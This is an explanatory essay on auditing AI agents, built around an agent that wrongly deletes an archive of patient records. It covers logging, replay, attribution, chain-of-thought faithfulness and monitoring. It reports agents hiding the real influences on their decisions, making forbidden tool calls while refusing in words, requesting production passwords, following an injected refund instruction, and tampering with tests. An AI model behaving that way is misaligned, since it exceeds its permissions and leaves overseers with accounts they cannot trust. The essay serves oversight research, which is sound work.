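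Tying the explanation to evidence is a real improvement on a bare summary, but the storage agent would still have passed these checks. Comparing the plan with the trace catches an agent that departs from its announced plan, whereas this agent followed a bad plan, which was to find unused volumes and delete them. The list of rejected alternatives has a similar weakness, since it can include only the ones the agent wrote down. Raza and colleagues leave tests of the packet in working systems to future research.

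FINOS deals with how much to log in the first place, and sets out four tiers:

- **Tier 0** keeps only basic security events, plus a document explaining why. It suits low-stakes work that humans review, or cases where leaking the data would be worse than losing the audit trail.
- **Tier 1** keeps inputs, data sources, timestamps, tool calls and outcomes. It should let engineers reconstruct what happened, without requiring why.
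- **Tier 2** adds reasoning, which the agent must write out before it calls a tool. FINOS recommends it for decisions that affect customers or have a significant business impact.
- **Tier 3** adds full context, protection against tampering and live monitoring, for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems. FINOS also ties it to record-keeping duties under the EU's AI Act.

The scheme first tries to capture an agent's reasons at Tier 2, and FINOS acknowledges the obstacles. Writing out reasoning takes more computing, and some providers hide part of their models' reasoning, so their customers can't reach full Tier 3. In the storage example, Tier 2 would have added very little because the company already had the agent's written reasoning, which was that the volume appeared unused.

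Choosing the tier is also difficult. Clearing out the idle disks was high-stakes only because of an archive that everyone had forgotten, so a sensible company might have judged the job moderate-stakes and picked Tier 1.

### Why a run rarely replays exactly

"Replaying" a record can mean either playing back the stored run or running the agent again from the stored state. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that plays back a run by supplying the stored model responses and tool results in order. Playback reconstructs events exactly, but the model makes no new decision. To learn whether the agent would delete the volume again, an auditor needs a rerun, in which the model reads the stored state and generates a new response.

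Reruns differ partly because the model samples its words. Engineers can turn this off by making the model always take the likeliest token (a word or part of a word), but hosted models still give varying answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result:

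$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers when computing each answer. The agent's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The numerical difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses. As *AgentReplay* (2026) notes, one changed token then leads to a different continuation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the chips also changes responses, and that models that reason at length are affected most.

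Some researchers are more optimistic about reproducing an agent's output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which over 98% of tokens were identical when the sampling settings stayed fixed. But if each token matched independently with 98% probability, a passage of 100 tokens would match in full only about 13% of the time. The paper also cites experiments that achieved exact repetition on fixed hardware, which would be very useful to an auditor who controls the machines. However, an auditor mostly cares whether the action changes, and two differently worded responses can lead to the same action, such as a deletion. The tool in Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often the action matches instead of guaranteeing an exact copy.

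The outside world is a bigger obstacle, because the old volume no longer exists and anything else the agent consulted may have changed. An auditor therefore needs a copy of the environment, and good copies are hard to make. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and executed the agents' recorded code again without a language model. This removed the model's randomness, but still only 42 runs matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched.

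Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in text, such as login expiry times. But in four replays, the database contents differed even though the output and test results matched, so an auditor who checked only what the agent saw would have missed the difference.

Reruns can be very informative when the simulator is good enough. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnar, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model queries a driving simulator, for example about what a car would have done if another car had not been there. Another model judged the resulting explanations at least 7.7% more correct than those the same models produced without the method. The test covered ten traffic scenarios with at most five vehicles, a much smaller environment than a company's cloud account.

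Finally, providers update and retire models, so the version named in the log may no longer be available. Even the right version may start from a different state, because servers keep the results of earlier calculations to save time. In an audit cited by Shah and Kathrotia, an agent abandoned a line of work but the server kept the calculations from it. Those calculations changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases. The abandoned text no longer appeared in the request, so a record of everything the harness sent would not have revealed the difference.

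### When one agent asks another

Suppose the main agent has read the company's rule about archives and asks a sub-agent, which has never seen the rule, to "delete the volumes no machine is using". The sub-agent finds the old volume and deletes it. The main agent never ordered anyone to delete an archive, and the sub-agent did what it was asked.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the accountability gap. It recommends that agents log every request with the caller's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. Its sample code also stores the ID of the calling task, which lets an auditor rebuild the chain of requests. But the code stores only the task's ID, not its description. Unless the company stores the description elsewhere, nobody will be able to see that the rule about archives got lost between the two agents.

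Permissions can go astray too. A harness can check that a sub-agent never has more permissions than the agent that called it,

$$P_{\text{sub}} \subseteq P_{\text{main}},$$

which stops a sub-agent from gaining powers on the way down. It would not have saved the archive, because the main agent was also allowed to delete volumes. Approvals need separate care. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that when agents retry or delegate a task, they can execute a single human approval several times. A log that says only "approved" would hide this, so the record should count how often the agents have used each approval.

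Raza and colleagues suggest linking the explanation packets of all the agents involved, so that an auditor can see which agent decided what. That would help, but knowing which agent caused a failure doesn't settle who should answer for it. Zhu and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes diffuse when agents keep handing decisions on. Shah and Kathrotia point to a more formal result: once the combined autonomy of a team of humans and agents passes a certain threshold and its members influence each other in a loop, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements of accountability at once. On this analysis, better audits can't solve the problem, so companies near the threshold will have to limit their agents' autonomy. It isn't clear how many companies are that close.

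### Scoring the inputs

A record shows what information the agent had, but not which parts affected its decision. Feature attribution is meant to show this by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to an output. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Take a simple model that rates how safe it is to delete a volume, from 0 to 1, and looks at two features: whether the volume has been idle for months, and whether it is detached, meaning that no machine is connected to it. Write $v(S)$ for the model's rating when it knows only the features in the set $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$, out of a set $N$ of $n$ features, is

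$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the rating when the model receives feature $i$ in addition to the features it already has. Weighting these changes by the fraction gives their average over every order in which the model could receive the features. With two features there are two orders, so each counts for half.

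Suppose Model A gives a rating of 0.10 when it knows nothing, 0.40 when it knows only that the volume is idle, 0.20 when it knows only that it is detached, and 0.90 when it knows both. Then

$$\phi_{\text{idle}} = \tfrac12(0.40-0.10) + \tfrac12(0.90-0.20) = 0.50,$$
$$\phi_{\text{detached}} = \tfrac12(0.20-0.10) + \tfrac12(0.90-0.40) = 0.30.$$

The two values add up to 0.80, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Idleness gets more of the credit.

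Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a rating for every subset of features, which means $2^n$ ratings for $n$ features, or over a million for twenty. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is a family of methods for computing or approximating these values. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation, and they hold only for inputs close to the original.

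Even when the scores are exact, they can leave out what an auditor wants to know. Compare Model A with a Model B that has different ratings but the same Shapley values:

| What the model knows | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Idle only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Detached only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value, idle | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value, detached | 0.30 | 0.30 |

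If the company deletes any volume with a rating above 0.5, it deletes this one under either model. Without the information that the volume was detached, the company would have kept it under Model A but still deleted it under Model B. That information therefore made the difference only for Model A, which an auditor couldn't learn from the scores.

### From one output to hundreds of steps

The problems with feature attribution are considerably worse for agents. The state just before the deletion may run to many thousands of tokens, including text the agent wrote earlier. If an attribution method gave its highest score to the agent's sentence "the volume appears unused", it might well be right, but the auditor would still have to ask why the agent wrote that sentence, and then ask the same about the step before. Chaduvula and colleagues make the related point that people want to know why an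 agent chose this action now over the others open to it, and that scores for single outputs don't combine into an answer.

Treating the parts of the agent as the features instead doesn't show how much perception, planning and tool use each contributed. Zhu and colleagues explain that Shapley values require a sensible result for every subset of parts, and an agent that can plan but not perceive produces nothing useful.

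Jaineet Shah's tool avoids the problem by treating the steps of a run as the features. It keeps some steps as they were, has the model redo the others, and measures how often the run still ends badly. In one test, Shah planted a failure that happened only if two particular steps both went wrong. The correct attribution was 0.91 split equally between them, and the tool gave them 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for an irrelevant third step. This result is encouraging, but the method requires many reruns and doesn't handle real tools with side effects.

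In Shah's main example, a customer service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to comply, and issues the refund one step later. A step-by-step method is useful here because the step that issues the refund only carries out an earlier decision. Reading the log is an unreliable way to find such decisions. On Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs, the best of the first three methods picked the right step 14.2% of the time, although Shah and Kathrotia note that later methods that trace dependencies between steps have done better.

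### Attribution and traces side by side

Chaduvula and colleagues tried both approaches. For feature attribution, they trained two small models to decide from the text of a job advert whether the job was in IT. They ranked the words that mattered, altered the inputs slightly and ranked them again. Spearman's correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when the order stays the same, was 0.86 for a simple statistical model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

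The agent data came from runs on two benchmarks. On TAU-bench Airline, an agent running OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 customer service tasks, such as rebooking flights. On AssistantBench, an agent running GPT-4.1 attempted 33 web research tasks. GPT-5 then read the trace of each run, without access to the outcome, and judged whether the agent had violated each of six rubrics. One rubric, state tracking, required the agent to keep a consistent picture of the situation. For example, an agent that cancelled a flight and later treated the booking as valid would violate it.

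On the airline tasks, GPT-5 found state-tracking errors in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one.

These numbers rest on very little data. The percentages imply that 16 runs had a state-tracking error and that ten of those failed. They also imply 31 successes overall, but the paper reports 28 elsewhere. The pattern disappears on AssistantBench, but only two runs succeeded there, too few to show much. All the judgments come from one AI model, and Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that this makes them partly subjective. The results also do not show that losing track caused the failures, since a hard task could make an agent both lose track and fail. On the airline tasks, tool-use errors were more common in successful runs, perhaps because those agents were attempting more complicated things.

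Chaduvula and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They trained a simple model to predict success from GPT-5's six judgments, then used SHAP to see which judgments most affected its predictions. Following the user's intent ranked first, and state tracking second. This is a reasonable summary of 50 runs, but it can't show where any one run went wrong.

The paper concludes that traces can diagnose agents' failures and feature attribution can't. This may well be right, but the experiments didn't test the two methods in the same way. They measured whether the attributions were stable and whether the trace judgments were associated with failure. The case against feature attribution for agents rests mostly on the paper's arguments about long runs. The traces gave a list of places to look, which is still useful to an auditor facing a run of several hundred steps.

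### How far a complete record goes

If the storage company had kept everything listed in the first table, and stored the hashes somewhere it didn't control, the auditor could say exactly what happened, including what the main agent had asked any sub-agent to do.

The record would mostly settle whether the deletion was authorised. But people at the company have to decide whether they meant "no longer in use" to cover an untouched archive, because no evidence about the agent could settle that.

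An action record can help auditors test whether the agent would take the same action again, but only by providing a starting state for reruns. Reruns are useful if the model is still available and the copy of the system is accurate.

A complete record is most useful for ruling out explanations of why the agent did it. If the harness loaded no note describing the volume as test data, a false memory can't be the cause. If no other volume had a similar name, the agent probably didn't confuse two of them. If nothing in its input mentioned a clinic or patients, it can't have noticed the patient records and ignored them.

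But suppose the agent's input included a list of the volume's folders, and one was called "patients_2019". The agent may have missed the name, or it may have noticed it and deleted the volume anyway to cut costs. The record is complete and accurate, but it is consistent with both explanations. The only part that could help distinguish them is the agent's statement that the volume appeared unused, and the agent could have written that in either case.

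## Whether an agent's written reasoning gives its real reasons

The storage agent wrote that it deleted the volume because it appeared unused. If that was the real reason, the auditor can stop looking for other causes, such as a false note or a full quota. Whether the auditor should believe the explanation depends on how closely an agent's written reasoning tends to match what drives its actions.

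### Faithful, plausible and correct

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what makes a chain of thought faithful. The steps must matter, so that replacing one with its opposite could change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning rather than on an undisclosed motive. The reasoning must also include every factor that made an important difference, though it needn't describe every calculation inside the model. Barez and colleagues also want the reasoning to be sound, but concede that a model can reason badly and report it accurately. An auditor should drop the soundness requirement, because a faithful record of a mistake is very useful in an audit.

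Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the model's internal computation found that it relied partly on memorised patterns, such as the rough result of adding something near 36 to something near 60. The model instead described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one, and omitted the memorised patterns.

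Reasoning can also be faithful but incorrect. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to move files without touching locked ones. The agent sometimes lost track of which files were locked, concluded in its reasoning that a locked file was unlocked, and moved it. The conclusion was false, but it was probably the agent's real reason for moving the file.

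A correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that correctly answered "Animorphs" to a question about books after assuming, without checking, that a phrase in the question referred to a particular book in that series. They call this reasoning unfaithful because the evidence didn't support it. It could still be faithful in the sense used here, which is that it gives the agent's real reasons, since the agent may have reached its answer through an unchecked guess. A company that buys a tool to check for "faithful reasoning" should therefore ask whether the tool measures if the evidence supports the reasoning or if the reasoning gives the agent's real reasons.

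Researchers often overlook these distinctions. Barez and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. It classified 21.7% of them as having methods or safety arguments that would fail if the written reasoning didn't match the model's computation. Among the medical papers, it put 14 of 35 in this group.

### Why the text might contain the reasons, and why it might not

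The two parts of an agent's action $a_t$, the written reasoning $c_t$ and the command $d_t$, come one after the other:

$$c_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad d_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, c_t).$$

The reasoning can affect the command because the model reads it before writing the command. But the model also reads the whole state $s_t$, so it can base the command on something in the state that the reasoning never mentions.

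The best argument for expecting faithful reasoning is that models need to write out their steps to solve hard tasks. A language model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces each token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. The written steps then show how the answer was reached. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes similar evidence that models rely more on their written reasoning when problems require more computation and when developers have trained them specifically to reason. Large models without that training often don't rely on what they write.

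Easy decisions don't have this protection, because a model that can answer a question immediately may still write several paragraphs about it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

Even on harder problems, a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to calculate the perimeter without explaining the change. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have done some of the calculation outside the text.

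### The hint test

Since researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, they often plant one and see whether the model reports it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
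3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, count the reasoning as unfaithful.

The model gave a different answer without the hint, so an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out an important factor. Another AI model usually checks whether the explanation mentions it. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, this judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, so a substantial share of its judgments could be wrong.

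The test goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Barez and colleagues recount it, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always appeared in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, but it never appeared in their written reasoning. When the pattern led to wrong answers, the models produced detailed arguments for them, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

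In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it mattered, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* puts Chen's result well under 20%. The two summaries probably average over different models and hints, so it's safer to conclude only that the models usually didn't mention the hint. Chen's team also found that training models to get answers right made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

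Sometimes the model leaves out the hint and also writes reasoning to fit it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

### Newer models, and hints that arrive through tools

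An agent gets much of its information from tools rather than from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of information affects what the agent reports. They asked 15 models opinion questions and put an identically worded clue to the user's views in either the user's message or a tool result. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the clue showed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The 15 included some of the largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

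The answers followed the user's views about half the time. Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded it less often when the clue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models were also less likely to record the decision when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when they read a summary.

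A low recording rate matters more if the model follows the clue often, so the paper combines the two:

$$\text{silent tailoring} = \text{share that follow the clue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record it}).$$

If half the answers follow the clue and 40% of those record the decision, then 30% of all answers follow the clue without recording the decision. Every model did worse with tools on this measure too, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

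Instructions didn't reliably narrow the gap. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because they became less open about clues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

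The exact rates depend on which AI model judges the reasoning, but a second judge from another company found the same pattern. A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves and asked the models for opinions rather than commands. The result is still a problem for audits. In the storage example, the labels and the quota would both have reached the agent through tools, so if agents behave like these models, the agent's reasoning is especially likely to leave out their influence.

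### What a mention or an omission proves

A model can mention a hint without faithfully describing how it used it. It might write out an independent solution and mention the professor only at the end, as a check, or call the professor's view one consideration among several, when that view actually decided the answer. This is why Gema and colleagues looked for a stated decision to act on the clue rather than a mere mention. Even an honest account of the hint could omit some other influence that nobody planted, so passing the hint test is necessary but not sufficient for a complete explanation.

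Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission also proves less than it seems to. On three small models, the standard test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful. But when they replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint. The reasoning clearly affected the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint. They conclude that much of the reasoning labelled unfaithful is merely incomplete, because any short account of a complicated process has to leave things out.

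As evidence, the researchers sampled each model's reasoning many times to estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the estimated chance reached almost 90% for one model at $k = 16$ but stayed below 50% for the other two.

That doesn't help an auditor much, because only one piece of reasoning preceded the deletion. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of mentioning the hint, then

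$$1 - (1-p)^{16} = 0.9 \quad \text{gives} \quad p \approx 0.13,$$

so any single attempt would still leave the hint out about 87% of the time. Nor can a lack of space be the whole explanation. When the hint was a hidden answer in the question's formatting, extra attempts made almost no difference, although mentioning it would have taken no more words than mentioning a professor.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a failed hint test doesn't make the reasoning worthless, but the factor it leaves out may be the one that matters most in an audit. If the storage agent wrote three accurate sentences about idle volumes but left out that it was trying to free its quota, the company would be missing a reason it needed to know, whether the reasoning was called "incomplete" or "unfaithful".

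### Why no single run can be labelled

A model might have given the hinted answer anyway, which makes the test harder to interpret. Suppose it chooses option B in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 with one. Since about 30 runs would have ended in B regardless, the hint must account for at least 30 of the 60, or

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.60} = 50\%.$$

The true share could be higher. Nobody can tell which runs the hint changed, because no one can observe the same run without the hint. Epidemiologists face the same problem. If a chemical doubles the rate of a cancer among factory workers, it caused at least half of the workers' cases, but a doctor usually can't tell which ones.

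Researchers can still draw conclusions about the group. If only 20 of the 60 runs mention the hint, at least 10 of the runs it changed must not have mentioned it. If 40 mention it, every changed run may have mentioned it, but this isn't certain. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this minimum share to score how well a monitor can read a model's reasoning, and counts only questions on which the hint had an effect.

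Like earlier tests, Zaman and Srivastava's standard test avoids most of this problem by turning sampling off, so researchers can attribute a changed answer to the hint. However, agents usually run with sampling on.

The same limit applies to an audit. Suppose the storage agent deletes the volume in 60% of reruns with the manager's note and in 30% of reruns without it. The company should correct the note, since it doubles the risk. But the auditor can say only that there is at least an even chance that the note caused the deletion of the clinic's archive.

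### Swapping an agent's reasoning

The hint test shows whether the agent's written reasoning mentions something in its situation, but not whether the reasoning affects what the agent does. Researchers can test for that effect by keeping the situation fixed and changing the reasoning.

Mouseli and Moayedi did this in October 2026 with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each acted as an agent in a simulated file system and had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. From time to time, the agent received a message that a file's lock had changed. The message didn't give the new setting, so the agent had to work out each lock's current state from the history.

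Both models broke the rule far less often when they reasoned in writing before each command. The share of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule fell from 22.8% to about 2%, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%. The content of the reasoning mattered, since a string of dots of the same length gave no clear benefit. An accurate table of the locks helped, but much less than the model's own reasoning.

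For the swap, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. They had the model reason about each, then gave it the reasoning from the other history and recorded its next command. The table shows how often the agent moved the file.

| What the history shows | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File unlocked | File unlocked | 45 | 41 |
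| File locked | File unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| File locked | File locked | 0 | 0 |
| File unlocked | File locked | At most 2 | At most 2 |

The agents followed the reasoning almost completely, even when it contradicted the history they were given. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found a similar effect outside agent tasks. It tested hints, inserted into models' reasoning, that steered them away from something they otherwise included in over 99% of answers. With the hints, two Qwen models included it in less than 15% of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% or 44%, depending on the hint.

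The swap had less effect in a harder version, in which the lock changed once after the history gave its setting. Qwen3-8B still followed the supplied reasoning and moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, up from 4 with its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed, moving the file in 12 of 303 pairs, up from 7. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the command changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan its reasoning ended with, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every earlier step affected the command.

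The study tested small models from one developer in a very simple environment, and larger models may rely less on their written reasoning. It also doesn't show that the reasoning was complete. Suppose an agent has the goal of freeing its quota, writes that a volume appears unused, and then deletes the volume based on that sentence. Replacing the sentence might well prevent the deletion, even though the original sentence didn't give the agent's real motive.

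### Decisions that come before the text

If a model has made its decision before it starts writing, the reasoning can only justify that decision. Researchers test for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict with high confidence whether a model would call a tool, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning.

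Being able to predict a model's decision doesn't show that the model has already made it, just as a weather forecaster can predict that someone will take an umbrella before they have thought about it. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also altered the internal activity that the probe had picked out. This reversed the model's decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the tasks. The written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of arguing against it. In these cases, the researchers knew their intervention had changed the decision, but the reasoning gave a different explanation.

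In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model needs a tool, rather than whether it will use one. They gave six models tasks ranging from simple sums to multiplying numbers in the trillions, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed without it. Before the model wrote anything, a probe could distinguish tasks that needed a tool from those that didn't with a score of 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the models often called tools for easy tasks. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped only partly, and two Llama models did much worse because they described calling a tool but never produced a valid call.

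Sun and colleagues may go too far in saying that the models "already know" when they need tools. The probe may have detected only that a question looked difficult, which a person could often tell by reading it.

Other results suggest that some decisions do form during the reasoning. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) tried to detect when Qwen3-4B was about to make an unnecessary tool call. The detector scored 0.08 before the reasoning and 0.68 at the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Failures to make a necessary call were already fairly predictable at the start. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene. A model that answered directly had decided before it wrote anything, but the decision of a model that reasoned first became readable only near the end of its reasoning.

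Researchers can also mistake a passing thought for a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) couldn't reproduce early readable answers in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Just before the model mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe usually pointed to that option rather than to the final answer. The paper treats this result only as supporting evidence because one of its controls failed, but the result is a good reason to be careful with claims that a model chose its answer in advance.

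Taken together, the tool-call studies suggest that whether a model decides before it reasons depends on the model and on how much reasoning the decision needs.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

What an agent tells the user can also differ from what it does. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tried to get six models to make forbidden tool calls, such as retrieving patients' records. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also called tools to query and export the data.

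Some models often made a forbidden tool call while refusing the request in writing. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the problem, but 219 cases remained across the six models. The tests date from February 2026, and newer models may do better. The results show that testing a model's written refusals can't establish which actions it will refuse to take.

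The mismatch isn't always a sign of dishonesty. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message the model wrote after its last tool call, so a model could have retrieved the records, realized what they were and then refused to share them. They doubt this explains most cases, since 76% of the 219 involved a single forbidden call. But a late change of mind would also produce one call followed by a refusal. Either way, the agent accessed the records, and an auditor would learn that from the action record rather than the reply.

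The chain of thought sometimes revealed more than the reply. In one test, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and wrote that it shouldn't help bypass security. It then requested four production passwords and keys, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. A keyword search put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs in this category, though nobody measured the search's accuracy. The excuse may or may not have been Claude's real reason, but the text showed that Claude had noticed the danger, which an auditor couldn't have learned from the tool calls alone.

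### How the results fit together

The swap experiment and the hint tests measure different things, though their results seem to conflict over whether written reasoning matters. Mouseli and Moayedi show that reasoning can strongly affect the next command, while the hint tests show that it often omits what led the model to its conclusion. Both can be true of the same decision, so an auditor who confirms that an agent acted on its reasoning still has to ask what shaped that reasoning.

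Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the agent couldn't have done the task without it. If the storage agent had matched forty volumes against months of backup logs, its notes would probably show how it did so, and an error in them would be a plausible cause of a wrong deletion. But deciding to delete one idle volume takes almost no reasoning, so the note "the volume appears unused" is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

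A company can make an agent's written reasoning more useful by asking for claims it can check. Before an agent deletes a storage volume, for example, the company could require it to list where every other copy of the data is stored, rather than explain why it wants to delete the volume. A program could then check the list against the storage system before allowing the deletion. The agent might still not disclose its real reasons, but the company would no longer have to rely on the agent's claim that the data was safe to delete.

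## Whether a reader can detect what matters in the reasoning

An agent's reasoning can be useful to an auditor even if it leaves out most of what happened inside the model. Suppose the storage agent had written, "There's a folder called patients_2019, but the quota is nearly full, so I'll delete the volume." The company couldn't tell from this how the model weighed the two facts, or whether a third one mattered, but it would know enough to withdraw the agent.

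### Incomplete but revealing

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. These properties may involve misconduct, such as deception, or something harmless, such as whether the agent used a particular hint. Reasoning is monitorable if it contains enough for the reader to answer the question at hand, even if it doesn't match the process behind the decision, as faithful reasoning must. The same text can therefore be monitorable for one question but not another. The sentence about the folder shows that the agent had noticed the patient records, but not whether a note in its memory also affected the decision.

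Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) illustrate the difference with long multiplication in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. An agent that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 may not write that step down, which makes its reasoning slightly unfaithful, but a reader who also knows it can follow the rest. Guan and colleagues argue that full faithfulness is more than a safety measure needs and may be impossible to measure. They are right about steps that a reader can fill in, but a reader can't fill in an unwritten motive, and motives are often what an auditor is looking for.

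Monitoring can fail because the text lacks the relevant information or because the reader doesn't understand it, so monitorability depends on the reader as well as the agent. A note that "vol-7f has no attachments" might alarm an engineer who knows that the company detaches its archive volumes, but mean nothing to a lawyer.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring monitorability by whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. This gives a lower bound, since an automated monitor may be able to follow text that a person can't. The measure doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful, so a clear but false account could score well.

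The reader doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, reports that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger model o3-mini for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. That is encouraging for companies that want to use an older model they trust more to check a new agent.

### Three kinds of test

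In December 2025, Guan's team published a suite of 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. The work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The evaluations use three methods to establish what a monitor should have found.

Intervention evaluations build on the hint test. Researchers run an agent many times with and without some change to its situation, and the monitor judges from the reasoning whether the change influenced the result. Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions. Experts list the steps that a correct answer requires, and the monitor looks for them in the reasoning. For example, some of the suite's physics questions come with a list of the theorems needed to solve them, according to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026). In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor uses what the agent wrote to predict something researchers can check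 without the reasoning, such as whether a coding agent tampered with the tests it had to pass.

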